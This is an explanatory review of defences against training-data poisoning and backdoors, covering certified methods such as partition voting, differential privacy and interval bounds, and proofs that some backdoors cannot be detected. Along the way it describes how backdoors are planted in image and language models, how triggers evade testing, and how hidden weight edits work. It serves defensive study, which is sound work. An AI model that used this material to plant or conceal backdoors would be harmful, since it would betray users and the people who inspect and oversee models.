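# Defending a model against poisoned training data after the fact: robust training, model repair and what they guarantee

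## Poisoned data, hidden triggers and the position of the defender

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes, adds or removes a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers used fabricated network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Attackers later tried poisoning outside the laboratory. Spammers, for instance, sent Gmail millions of emails hoping to corrupt its spam filter.

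Defenders often cannot find the bad examples and remove them before training, which would be the natural first defence. Developers scrape the training text of a large language model from so many places that detecting poison in it "may be very difficult", according to NIST, and anyone who downloads a finished model never sees the data. Two kinds of defence remain. Robust training aims to produce a sound model even though an attacker has poisoned some of its data. Model repair changes the weights of a finished model to remove hidden behaviour, whether or not anyone has detected it.

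### How poison gets into a model

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over the training set, which is a sum with one term for each example. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error on them, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Anyone who writes some of the examples therefore adds their own terms to the sum, and gradient descent reduces those terms along with the rest.

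Attackers poison data for different purposes. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy. The crude method is to flip labels, which may require changing a large share of the data, and the victim can usually notice because ordinary performance metrics fall. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer on a few inputs chosen in advance, such as a malicious program that an antivirus classifier should label harmless. The attacker doesn't need to add a special signal to these inputs because they are already known.

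A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be any feature of the input, such as a patch of pixels, a word, a date or a topic. To use a patch or a code word, the attacker needs access to the training data and later to the model's input, to insert the trigger, whereas a date occurs without the attacker doing anything.

Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In a wrong-label attack (often called "dirty-label" in the literature), the attacker alters an example and gives it a false label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the input and the label stays correct. Clean-label attacks arise naturally when outsiders supply the examples and someone else labels them. For example, anyone can submit files to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software labels them. Clean-label attacks typically need more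 poisoned examples, but a person who checks the labels will find no errors.

### One attack in numbers

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 11,492 pairings of attack and defence, reports that a common image network with ordinary training classifies 93.65% of the test images correctly.

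Now suppose an attacker takes 2,500 of the training images, none of them airplanes, pastes a small white square into the corner of each and relabels them all "airplane". The poison rate, the share of training examples the attacker controls, is 5%. The following results are invented to show the arithmetic. The trained model classifies 9,320 of the 10,000 untouched test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93.2%. The tester then pastes the square into the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes, and the model labels 8,730 of them "airplane". The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, is 97%. Airplane images are excluded because "airplane" is their correct label.

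Clean accuracy and ASR are measured on different inputs, and a defence can change one without changing the other. A decent repair might cut the ASR to 5% and leave clean accuracy at 91.5%. A bad one might cut the ASR to zero by making the model label every picture a frog, with 10% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues also use a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate, which subtracts the fall in clean accuracy from the fall in ASR, adds one and halves the result. On these invented figures, the decent repair scores 0.95 and doing nothing scores 0.5. The bad repair scores 0.57, which is higher than doing nothing even though it ruins the model, so it seems safer to read the two numbers separately.

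Another measurement, robust accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. If a repair leaves an ASR of 5% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the model gives some other wrong answer on the remaining 35% of triggered images. On those images, the square no longer makes the model answer "airplane", but the repair has not restored the model's ability to classify the rest of the picture.

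### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the patch attack, considers a user who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out images. The paper's backdoored handwritten-digit classifiers would have passed this test. For networks trained to misread one chosen digit as another when a single bright pixel was present, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and in some cases lower. Another network, trained to label every digit as the next one up when the trigger was present, mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images.

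None of the held-back images contains the pixel, so accuracy on them does not measure the pixel's effect, and a larger test set of the same sort would not help. A tester would have to guess the trigger. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments such models read), there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers alone.

Testing inputs that are close to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave backdoored language models phrases that resembled the trigger without matching it, and the models mostly behaved normally. This is why there is interest in trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that acts like the unknown trigger.

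### Where a language model takes in poison

A language model goes through several rounds of training, each with its own data. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs by freezing the original weights and training only a small add-on made of thin matrices, which its maker can share as a separate file.

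Attackers can aim at any of these rounds, and they need little poison. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about twenty tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in documents that followed a trigger phrase with gibberish. A hundred such documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 made every model write gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and the attack worked about as well on it as on the smallest model, which was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a fixed number of poisoned ones worked.

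The percentage of poisoned examples is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort against a language model, so researchers also need to report the absolute number. Because open-ended text has no single right answer, they report utility, the quality of the model's ordinary output, instead of the clean accuracy used in image studies. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic training after pretraining, and they call earlier findings on this question, including those of the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, inconclusive.

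### Poisoned data or altered weights

Poisoning the data is one way to plant a backdoor, but the dishonest trainer Gu and colleagues describe may also change the training settings or write the weights by hand. NIST classifies the two routes separately, as data poisoning and model poisoning.

An attacker can quickly add a backdoor by editing a small fraction of a model's weights directly, without any poisoned training examples. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 5,500 of the 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small language model. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model print a short marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same at every position checked. However, eight prompts are a small test, and the marker word was harmless.

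Someone who downloads a model may have received either sort of damage and cannot tell which from its behaviour. The usual security check, comparing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of files), confirms only that the file is the one the publisher meant to distribute. The hashes will match even if the publisher planted a backdoor. The problem is somewhat narrower for adapters, which are small add-ons to a base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot alter the base model, because its weights are public and anyone can verify them by hash, so only the adapter is under suspicion. The attacker still aims for an adapter that scores like a benign one on held-out tests.

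The distinction limits what a defence can guarantee. A method that tolerates up to a hundred poisoned examples offers no guarantee against an attacker who edited the weights without poisoning any data.

### Three defenders

A defender's options depend first on what the defender has access to. The best-placed defender has the suspect data and controls the training, as does a company that fine-tunes a model on examples bought from contractors. It can drop examples, give them less weight, change the order of training, or train several models on different parts of the data.

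A defender who holds only the weights can inspect and change the model but not its training data. In most proposals, this defender also has a clean data budget, a set of trusted examples used for the repair. Wu and colleagues set it at 5% of the training set for the fine-tuning repairs in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, the same number that the attacker poisoned in the example above. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) describe a trusted clean set as a standard assumption in *SoK*, a review of 183 defence papers. However, they object to methods that require clean examples from the original training data, which someone who downloads a model can rarely obtain. They would prefer defences to use similar data from elsewhere.

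Papers differ in how much they assume this defender knows about the attack. In *Plato's Form* (2026), the defender doesn't know the trigger, the output it produces, or the subject area in which the backdoor operates. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also assumes no knowledge of the attack, but gives the defender a small set of verified clean samples. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the attacker's general aim, for example that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. This is a significant assumption, because a defender who guesses the wrong aim may prepare for the wrong attack.

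The weakest defender can only send queries and read the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) places a person who has downloaded a model from a public repository in this position. Such a person may lack the skills and tools to do more, but they do have the weights. A customer who rents a model over the internet is a clearer example. This customer can refuse suspicious inputs or change supplier but cannot repair the model.

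A defender in a stronger position also has the access of every weaker one, so the table shows the minimum access each defence needs. It draws mainly on the requirements that Wu and colleagues list for 32 defences, with additions from work on language models.

| Defence family | Least access | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data before training | Data and training | Usually a small clean set |
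| Robust training that isolates or neutralises suspect examples | Data and training | Often nothing more |
| Training many models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote | Data and training | Computing power for many models |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Weights | Clean data |
| Pruning (deleting the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor) | Weights | Usually clean data; a few methods need none |
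| Trigger inversion, then retraining against the trigger found | Weights | Clean data; often a trigger with a fixed pattern |
| Planting a known backdoor in order to remove an unknown one | Weights | Knowledge of the attacker's general aim |
| Comparing the weights with a trusted original (detection only) | Weights | A clean reference model |
| Screening inputs while the model runs | Queries | Usually some clean inputs |
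| Probing the model for odd outputs (detection only) | Queries | Nothing more |

Hardly any family of defences requires the trigger itself, but more often they depend on it indirectly, through assumptions about its form. NIST notes that methods for reconstructing triggers generally assume a fixed pattern, so they may miss a trigger that is a meaning or a style, or one that changes with each input. A clean reference model helps a great deal where one exists. Tanveer's edit was nearly invisible in the model's behaviour but stood out when the weights were compared directly with the originals. However, a defender who has a trusted original could often just use it instead.

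### What a guarantee has to specify

Suppose a repair lowers the ASR in the airplane example from 97% to 5%. That result covers only one attack, with one white square, on one set of test images. Most of the evidence in this field is of this kind. NIST observes that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for parts of cryptography, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

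A guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, so it must first define the attacker. It must specify whether the attacker can alter only the data or also the weights, and whether the guarantee holds against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to survive it. A proof normally covers every attacker within its stated limits, including adaptive ones, while experiments test only the attackers that researchers thought to imitate.

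The next thing to specify is the amount of poison, preferably as a number of examples. A proof that covers 50 poisoned documents does not cover the 250 that Souly and colleagues used, even if 250 is a tiny percentage of the training data.

Guarantees also differ in which inputs they cover. The strictest form is a certificate, which is a proof about the model's prediction on a single input *x*. If *D* is the dataset the defender received, the certificate proves that training on any dataset that differs from *D* in at most *k* examples would give the same prediction on *x*. So if the attacker changed at most *k* examples, the clean data would have led to the same prediction, and the defender need not know which examples are bad. Because that prediction can still be wrong, and each certificate covers only one input, researchers count the test inputs on which the model is both certified and correct.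 If they counted every certified input, the frog model would get a perfect score, because its prediction never changes for any *k*.

The last part of a guarantee is its probability and where the randomness comes from. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others hold with, say, 99.9% probability over random choices made during training or prediction, which the attacker cannot influence. An ASR of 5%, by contrast, is an average over test images, and an attacker can choose the image. An attacker who tries twenty triggered images, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

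## Proofs that limit what a given number of poisoned examples can do

Most robust training methods are supported by experiments but not proofs, because proofs about a single neural network are hard to get. One bad example changes every weight a little, and those changes affect every later training step. After thousands of steps, it is very difficult to work out what the model would have been without that example. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoided this problem by training many models that share no data, so that most of them never train on the bad example.

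### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) first splits the training set into *k* parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and divide the sum by *k*. The remainder determines which part the image belongs to. Since the hash depends only on the image itself, an attacker who adds or deletes other images cannot move it to a different part.

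They then train one model on each part. The same part must always produce the same model, so they sort its examples and fix the random seed before training. To classify a new image, all *k* models vote and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the lower-numbered class.

Now suppose an attacker inserts one example. It lands in one part, so the other *k* − 1 models come out exactly as they would have without it. The proof assumes the worst about the remaining model, namely that it switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, which shrinks the gap between them by two. Deleting an example can do the same damage and no more. The prediction is therefore safe against this many insertions and deletions:

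certified changes = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Strictly, the defender does this calculation for every rival class and keeps the smallest answer.

If 140 of 250 models vote "frog", 90 vote "airplane" and 20 vote for other classes, the gap is 50 votes. Switching 25 votes from "frog" to "airplane" gives both 115, so the certificate is 25 if ties go to "frog" and 24 if they go to "airplane".

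Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its hash may change and move it from one part of the training set to another. A certificate of 25 therefore covers 25 inserted images but only 12 altered ones.

The defender can calculate the certificate for any image, including one with a trigger on it, without knowing the trigger is there. If a picture of a frog with a trigger on it gets the votes above, then training on the clean data would also have produced the answer "frog", provided the attacker made no more than 25 changes. The certificate doesn't help if the trigger would have fooled the cleanly trained models too.

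### Certified results on images

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table shows how many insertions and deletions the certificates covered for at least half of the test images, counting an image only if the vote classified it correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes (median) |
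|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More parts raise the largest possible certificate, *k*/2, but leave each model with less data. This is worthwhile on MNIST, where a model can learn a fair amount about digits from 20 examples, but not on CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, the CIFAR-10 vote is already more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, though part of that gap may come from the different network design. The median certificate covers nine inserted images, or 0.018% of the training set.

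The airplane attack described earlier altered 2,500 images, which count as 5,000 changes under DPA. To certify even a unanimous vote against that many changes, the defender would have to split the training set into at least 10,000 parts of five images each, and five images are too few to train a useful CIFAR-10 model.

The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can only change labels. The defender can then trust the images and first train a network on all of them, without labels, to extract useful features. This makes training the models in the vote easier, since they only have to learn which features go with which label. Levine and Feizi also assign images to parts without using the labels, so a flipped label affects only one part and counts as one change. On CIFAR-10, this version had 89.02% accuracy and certified half the test images against 392 flipped labels. It certified half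 the test images against 645 flipped labels on MNIST and 176 on GTSRB. But assuming that the attacker can only change labels is a strong assumption, because it excludes clean-label attacks and any attack that stamps a trigger onto training images.

Randomised smoothing is an older way to get certificates. The defender adds random noise to the training data many times and takes the consensus of the resulting models. A few poisoned examples make little difference if the noise is large compared with the changes they introduce. Levine and Feizi compare their results with a smoothing method that randomly flips labels. That method works only for linear classifiers, where a formula gives the consensus without training thousands of models, and it certified the median CIFAR-10 image against 175 label flips. Adding noise to the images themselves has produced weaker certificates. According to Levine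 and Feizi, such a certificate covers distortion up to a limit on the total across every pixel in the training set, and the largest limit reported for a set of 13,007 digits amounted to two pixels.

DPA assumes that one wrong label can change a model's vote. This is most pessimistic when the parts are large, since one wrong label among 5,000 will rarely change a vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips it would take to switch each model's vote to each rival class, then finds the combination of models that an attacker could switch with the fewest flips. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this extra information certified up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 parts with the standard formula. The main results are for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation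 for which the calculation is exact and fast. They suggest that much of the apparent need for hundreds of parts comes from DPA's pessimistic assumption, though so far this has been shown only for label flips.

### Overlapping and random parts

Letting several models use each example also reduces the pessimism. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) hash the data into *k* × *d* small parts and give a copy of each part to *d* of the *k* × *d* models. Each model still trains on about 1/*k* of the data, and an inserted example can still affect 1/*k* of the models. The guarantee improves because the defender can look up how the affected models vote.

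Suppose *d* is 32, and of the 32 models that use a certain part, 16 vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 8 for other classes. If an attacker makes all 32 vote for the runner-up, each model that supported the winner shrinks the gap by two votes, and each that supported another class shrinks it by one. The 8 that already supported the runner-up don't change it. The gap therefore shrinks by 40 votes, whereas DPA's worst-case assumption would give 64. To certify against ten changes, the defender adds up the reductions for the ten parts where they are largest.

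With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, this raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images that were correctly classified and certified against ten changes from 46.44% to 50.31%. The largest gains on MNIST and GTSRB were 3.05 and 4.77 percentage points. Accuracy on clean data barely changed, but the defender has to train and run 1,600 models instead of 50.

Bagging draws each model's training examples at random, so one example may appear in several training sets or in none. Its certificates hold only with high probability, because the defender estimates the vote from a limited number of random draws. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, bagging and a similar method certified fewer than 40% of test images against ten poisoned examples and fewer than 25% against twenty, with a 0.1% error rate for the certificates. DPA certified more than 46% and about 34%, with no such error. The comparison isn't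 exact, because bagging covers a somewhat more general attacker. But bagging's errors add up when a service answers an unlimited number of queries, and there seems to be little reason to prefer it where DPA applies.

The voting argument doesn't require the examples to be independent of one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to graphs, where the data include links between items. The extension holds if changing one object never moves another object to a different part.

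### How close this is to the best possible

A guarantee against nine insertions among 50,000 images is weak. A better method might tolerate many more, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes an upper limit for any defence. For a given input, let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which the most data-efficient learning method can reliably classify it. The conjecture is that with a training set of *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of *N*/*n* poisoned examples and still classify that input correctly. It assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

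Intuitively, if a learner needs *n* examples to get a basic grasp of the task and one example in *n* is bad, a sample of that size will contain one bad example on average.

The conjecture has been proved for some artificial problems, but not for photographs or text. In the easiest of these problems, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into *k* groups and only has to find out which of *k* labels belongs to each group. This takes on the order of *k* clean examples, and poisoning about one example in *k* defeats every defence. The conjecture has also been proved for memorising unrelated inputs and for classes that form bell-shaped clouds of equal spread.

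If the lethal dose conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of optimal. Splitting *N* examples into parts of size *n* gives *N*/*n* models, each accurate enough for their votes to produce a clear majority, so the certificate is a constant fraction of *N*/*n*. Better certificates would have to come mainly from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by also training DPA's models on automatically distorted copies of their images. The models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. The number of poisoned examples that DPA tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

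The large certificates for label flips fit the same pattern, because good features reduce the number of labels a model needs. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi's model told the digit 1 from the digit 7 correctly in 95.5% of images, and they certified all of those images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, raise two objections to the conjecture. First, *n* is usually unknown and hard to determine, so the conjecture rarely gives a defender an actual number. Second, the conjecture can be far too pessimistic when an attacker can only insert examples and only wants to lower overall accuracy. They inserted 3% poison into the training data of undefended linear classifiers, using the best attacks available. The error rate rose by less than four percentage points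 for distinguishing the digits 6 and 9, but by more than 30 on the Enron email dataset. They traced much of the difference to how well separated the classes are and how far the attacker can push a poisoned example.

The conjecture is also encouraging, because it implies that a good defence should tolerate more poison as the clean data grow. Ordinary language-model training doesn't seem to do this. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, attacks succeeded with 250 poisoned documents however much clean text surrounded them. So better training methods should be possible, at least in principle.

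### Costs on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training sixteen small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but classifying the 50,000 validation images took 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6.

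The main drawback was the loss of accuracy, from 52.53% for the single model to 35.92% with three parts and 18.29% with sixteen. Even with sixteen parts, the method can certify predictions against at most eight insertions. The drop was smaller on an easier version of the task, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the model's top 100 guesses. Accuracy there fell from 97.03% to 83.17%.

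Wang and Feizi also tested real backdoor attacks that used far more poisoned images than the certificates cover. With a large black patch as the trigger and 32 poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) was 70.27% for a single model and 22.51% for a vote of sixteen models. With 384 poisoned images, it was above 97% for both. A one-pixel trigger was much harder for the models to learn, and voting reduced the ASR from 67.36% to 0.35% even with 1,281 poisoned images.

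Their explanation is that splitting the data leaves each part with the same poison rate but fewer poisoned examples. Each model sees about 80 of the 1,281 poisoned images, which may be too few to teach it a subtle trigger. This protection is useful but comes with no guarantee, and an attacker can overcome it with a more visible trigger or more poisoned examples.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect people whose records appear in a dataset, but it also limits how much one example can matter, as a poisoning defence must. A randomised training method is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. An outcome can be any set of trained models, such as all the models that label more than 90% of stamped images "airplane". A training method can be made differentially private by adding noise to the quantity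 it minimises or to the finished weights.

The poisoning bound follows because an attacker who changes *k* examples can do so one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any given training outcome by at most e^ε, so *k* changes multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this argument to limit how far an attacker can reduce the average distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. An altered example counts once in this bound, not twice as in DPA.

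Suppose training on clean data would produce a certain bad outcome with probability 0.1%, and the attacker poisons ten examples. With ε = 0.1, the poison can multiply that probability by at most e¹, or about 2.72, so it stays below 0.28%. With ε = 1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,026, which gives a bound of 22. That bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee that the outcome's probability stays below 1% after poisoning, the clean probability would have to be below one in 2.2 million. It might well be that low for a very specific backdoor, but retraining a model a few hundred times couldn't confirm it. For 250 poisoned documents, ε would have to be around 0.01 to keep the factor near 12.

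A common, weaker form of differential privacy also allows a small extra probability δ for each changed example, and these additions compound as well. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ten poisoned examples add about 0.13 to the bound, so even an outcome that clean training would never produce could have a probability of up to about 0.13.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two standard private learning methods. Their attacker knew the training data and the algorithm but not the random noise, and used rules of thumb to choose which examples to alter, then gradient descent to improve the alterations. The attacks succeeded once the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the bound allows, so either the bound is loose or a better attack exists. The models were simple, so the experiments are weak evidence about deep networks.

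Unlike DPA, differential privacy needs only one model, and its guarantee covers that model's behaviour on all inputs at once. However, the bound grows quickly with *k*.

### Bounding every set of weights the attacker could reach

Another approach leaves ordinary training mostly unchanged and analyses it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tracks an interval for each weight during training. Each interval starts as a single point. For each batch, the method calculates the lowest and highest gradients that any permitted poisoning could produce, including the effects of earlier poisoning, and widens the intervals accordingly. The final intervals contain every model the attacker could have caused. A prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other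 class.

If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the defender also has to clip the gradients, capping how much any single example can contribute. Suppose a batch contains 100 examples, each contributing a gradient between −1 and 1 for a given weight, and the attacker replaces five of them. The average gradient can shift by at most 5 × 2 / 100 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight can move by an extra 0.01 in either direction in one step. The method runs into trouble because these shifts can add up. Over 1,000 such steps they could reach 10 in either direction, which is enormous for a weight. The full calculation gives an even wider range, because the honest examples' gradients also become uncertain once the weights are.

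The intervals cover the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve. Sosnin and colleagues therefore get useful results mostly with small models, large batches, few passes through the data, and problems with two classes or a numerical output. They also set the attack budget for each batch, not for the whole dataset.

In one test, they fine-tuned the last part of a small network that sorts retinal scans into normal and abnormal, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a new and possibly poisoned category. They could prove that fine-tuning left the model at least as accurate as before with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or with small changes to the images in up to about 500 scans. The proofs against backdoors were much weaker. Even without poisoning, letting the attacker change each pixel by 0.009 at test time brought certified accuracy below 50%.

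They also bounded the errors of two other models, one that predicts household electricity use and one that steers a car. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method beat randomised smoothing only when few labels were flipped, and it never beat DPA. However, it used one model, while DPA used 3,000, and it typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

### Language models

DPA's certificate is designed for a single answer, but a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and a change to an early token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, handle this by having the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next. They distinguish stability, a guarantee that the attacker cannot change any token of the answer, from validity, a guarantee that the attacker cannot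 cause a particular harmful token or phrase.

Validity is often much easier to guarantee. Suppose 300 of 500 models vote for one harmless token, 200 for another and none for the harmful one. An attacker can change the answer from the first harmless token to the second by switching about 50 votes. Making the harmful token win takes about 167 switched votes, because it has to overtake both harmless tokens.

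Their largest experiment concerned tool calls, in which a model chooses an outside program to run. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and trained a low-rank adapter for a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to the training data to force a call to a different tool, which is close to the maximum possible. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though the defender could shorten this by running the models in parallel. Adapting only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 changes.

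According to *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), preference training still lacks a solid theoretical account of its robustness to poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker trained models of one to four billion parameters on 20 parts of a public preference dataset. Using a plain vote among the models, they certified that one poisoned example could not change the first token for 86% to 95% of prompts, or about the first six tokens on average. With nine poisoned examples, they could certify the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, and the average fell to half a token or less. The guarantees on validity held up better, with the vote ruling out a given unsafe answer for its first 20 to 25 tokens on average against one poisoned example, and for 8 or 9 tokens against nine.

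In an experiment, an attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates cover. It succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models and at most 5.73% against the vote.

These are small models by current standards, and the certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. A certificate for an ordinary prompt does not apply to the same prompt with a trigger added.

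### Why a downloaded model has no such certificate

All of these proofs depend on how the model was trained, and the finished weights don't contain that information. For example, someone could upload 250 models trained on the same poisoned data and describe them as a Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) ensemble. The models would agree with one another, so the gap in votes between the top two classes would be large. The certificate would still be invalid, because its proof assumes that each training example can affect only one model.

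Nobody can tell from a set of weights whether the trainer added the noise that differential privacy requires. A defender needs the starting weights, the data and the order of the batches to calculate the intervals of Sosnin and colleagues. A recipient who had all the data could repeat the training and compare the results, but would then have little reason to download the model. None of these proofs covers an attacker who edits the weights directly, as Tanveer did.

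The same gap affects defenders who do their own fine-tuning. All 500 adapters in the tool-call experiment start from one base model. If that model already contained a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, all 500 could vote for the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared, and the defender would calculate the highest possible certificate for that choice. Inspecting the base model first may not reveal the backdoor, since some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

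## Proofs about finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a proof that the bank may have no practical way to discover the backdoor.

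*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) credits them with the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. Suppose a tester receives a model that comes either from honest training or from the dishonest firm. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can identify the source noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A tester with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

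### Testers who can only send queries

The simplest construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The dishonest trainer adds a component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component gives whatever answer the trainer wants; otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

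This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Nobody has proved that they exist, but digital signatures would be impossible without them.

A tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot efficiently find an input on which they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester find others, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Blocking every known trigger therefore doesn't protect the model against new ones.

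Even a tester with the weights cannot find a working trigger, so trigger inversion fails too. But the tester might recognise the component that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide, so the proof of undetectability covers only testers who can only send queries.

### Testers who have the weights

The same 2022 paper shows how to hide backdoors from testers who have the model's weights. It does this for two simple families of model, each with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. One family uses random Fourier features, which take the cosine of random combinations of the inputs, and the other uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

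The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction. Shifting an input a little in that direction changes the model's answer. For the Fourier features, telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. For the ReLU networks, it is as hard as finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

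The tester can even have the training data and the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that the firm ran the right algorithm on the right data would help only if it also showed that the firm had generated the random numbers honestly.

These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The shift is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains an input and its triggered version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the Fourier version, an efficient attacker without the key can find alterations to inputs that work better than the backdoor. The key therefore gives its holder little advantage in that version.

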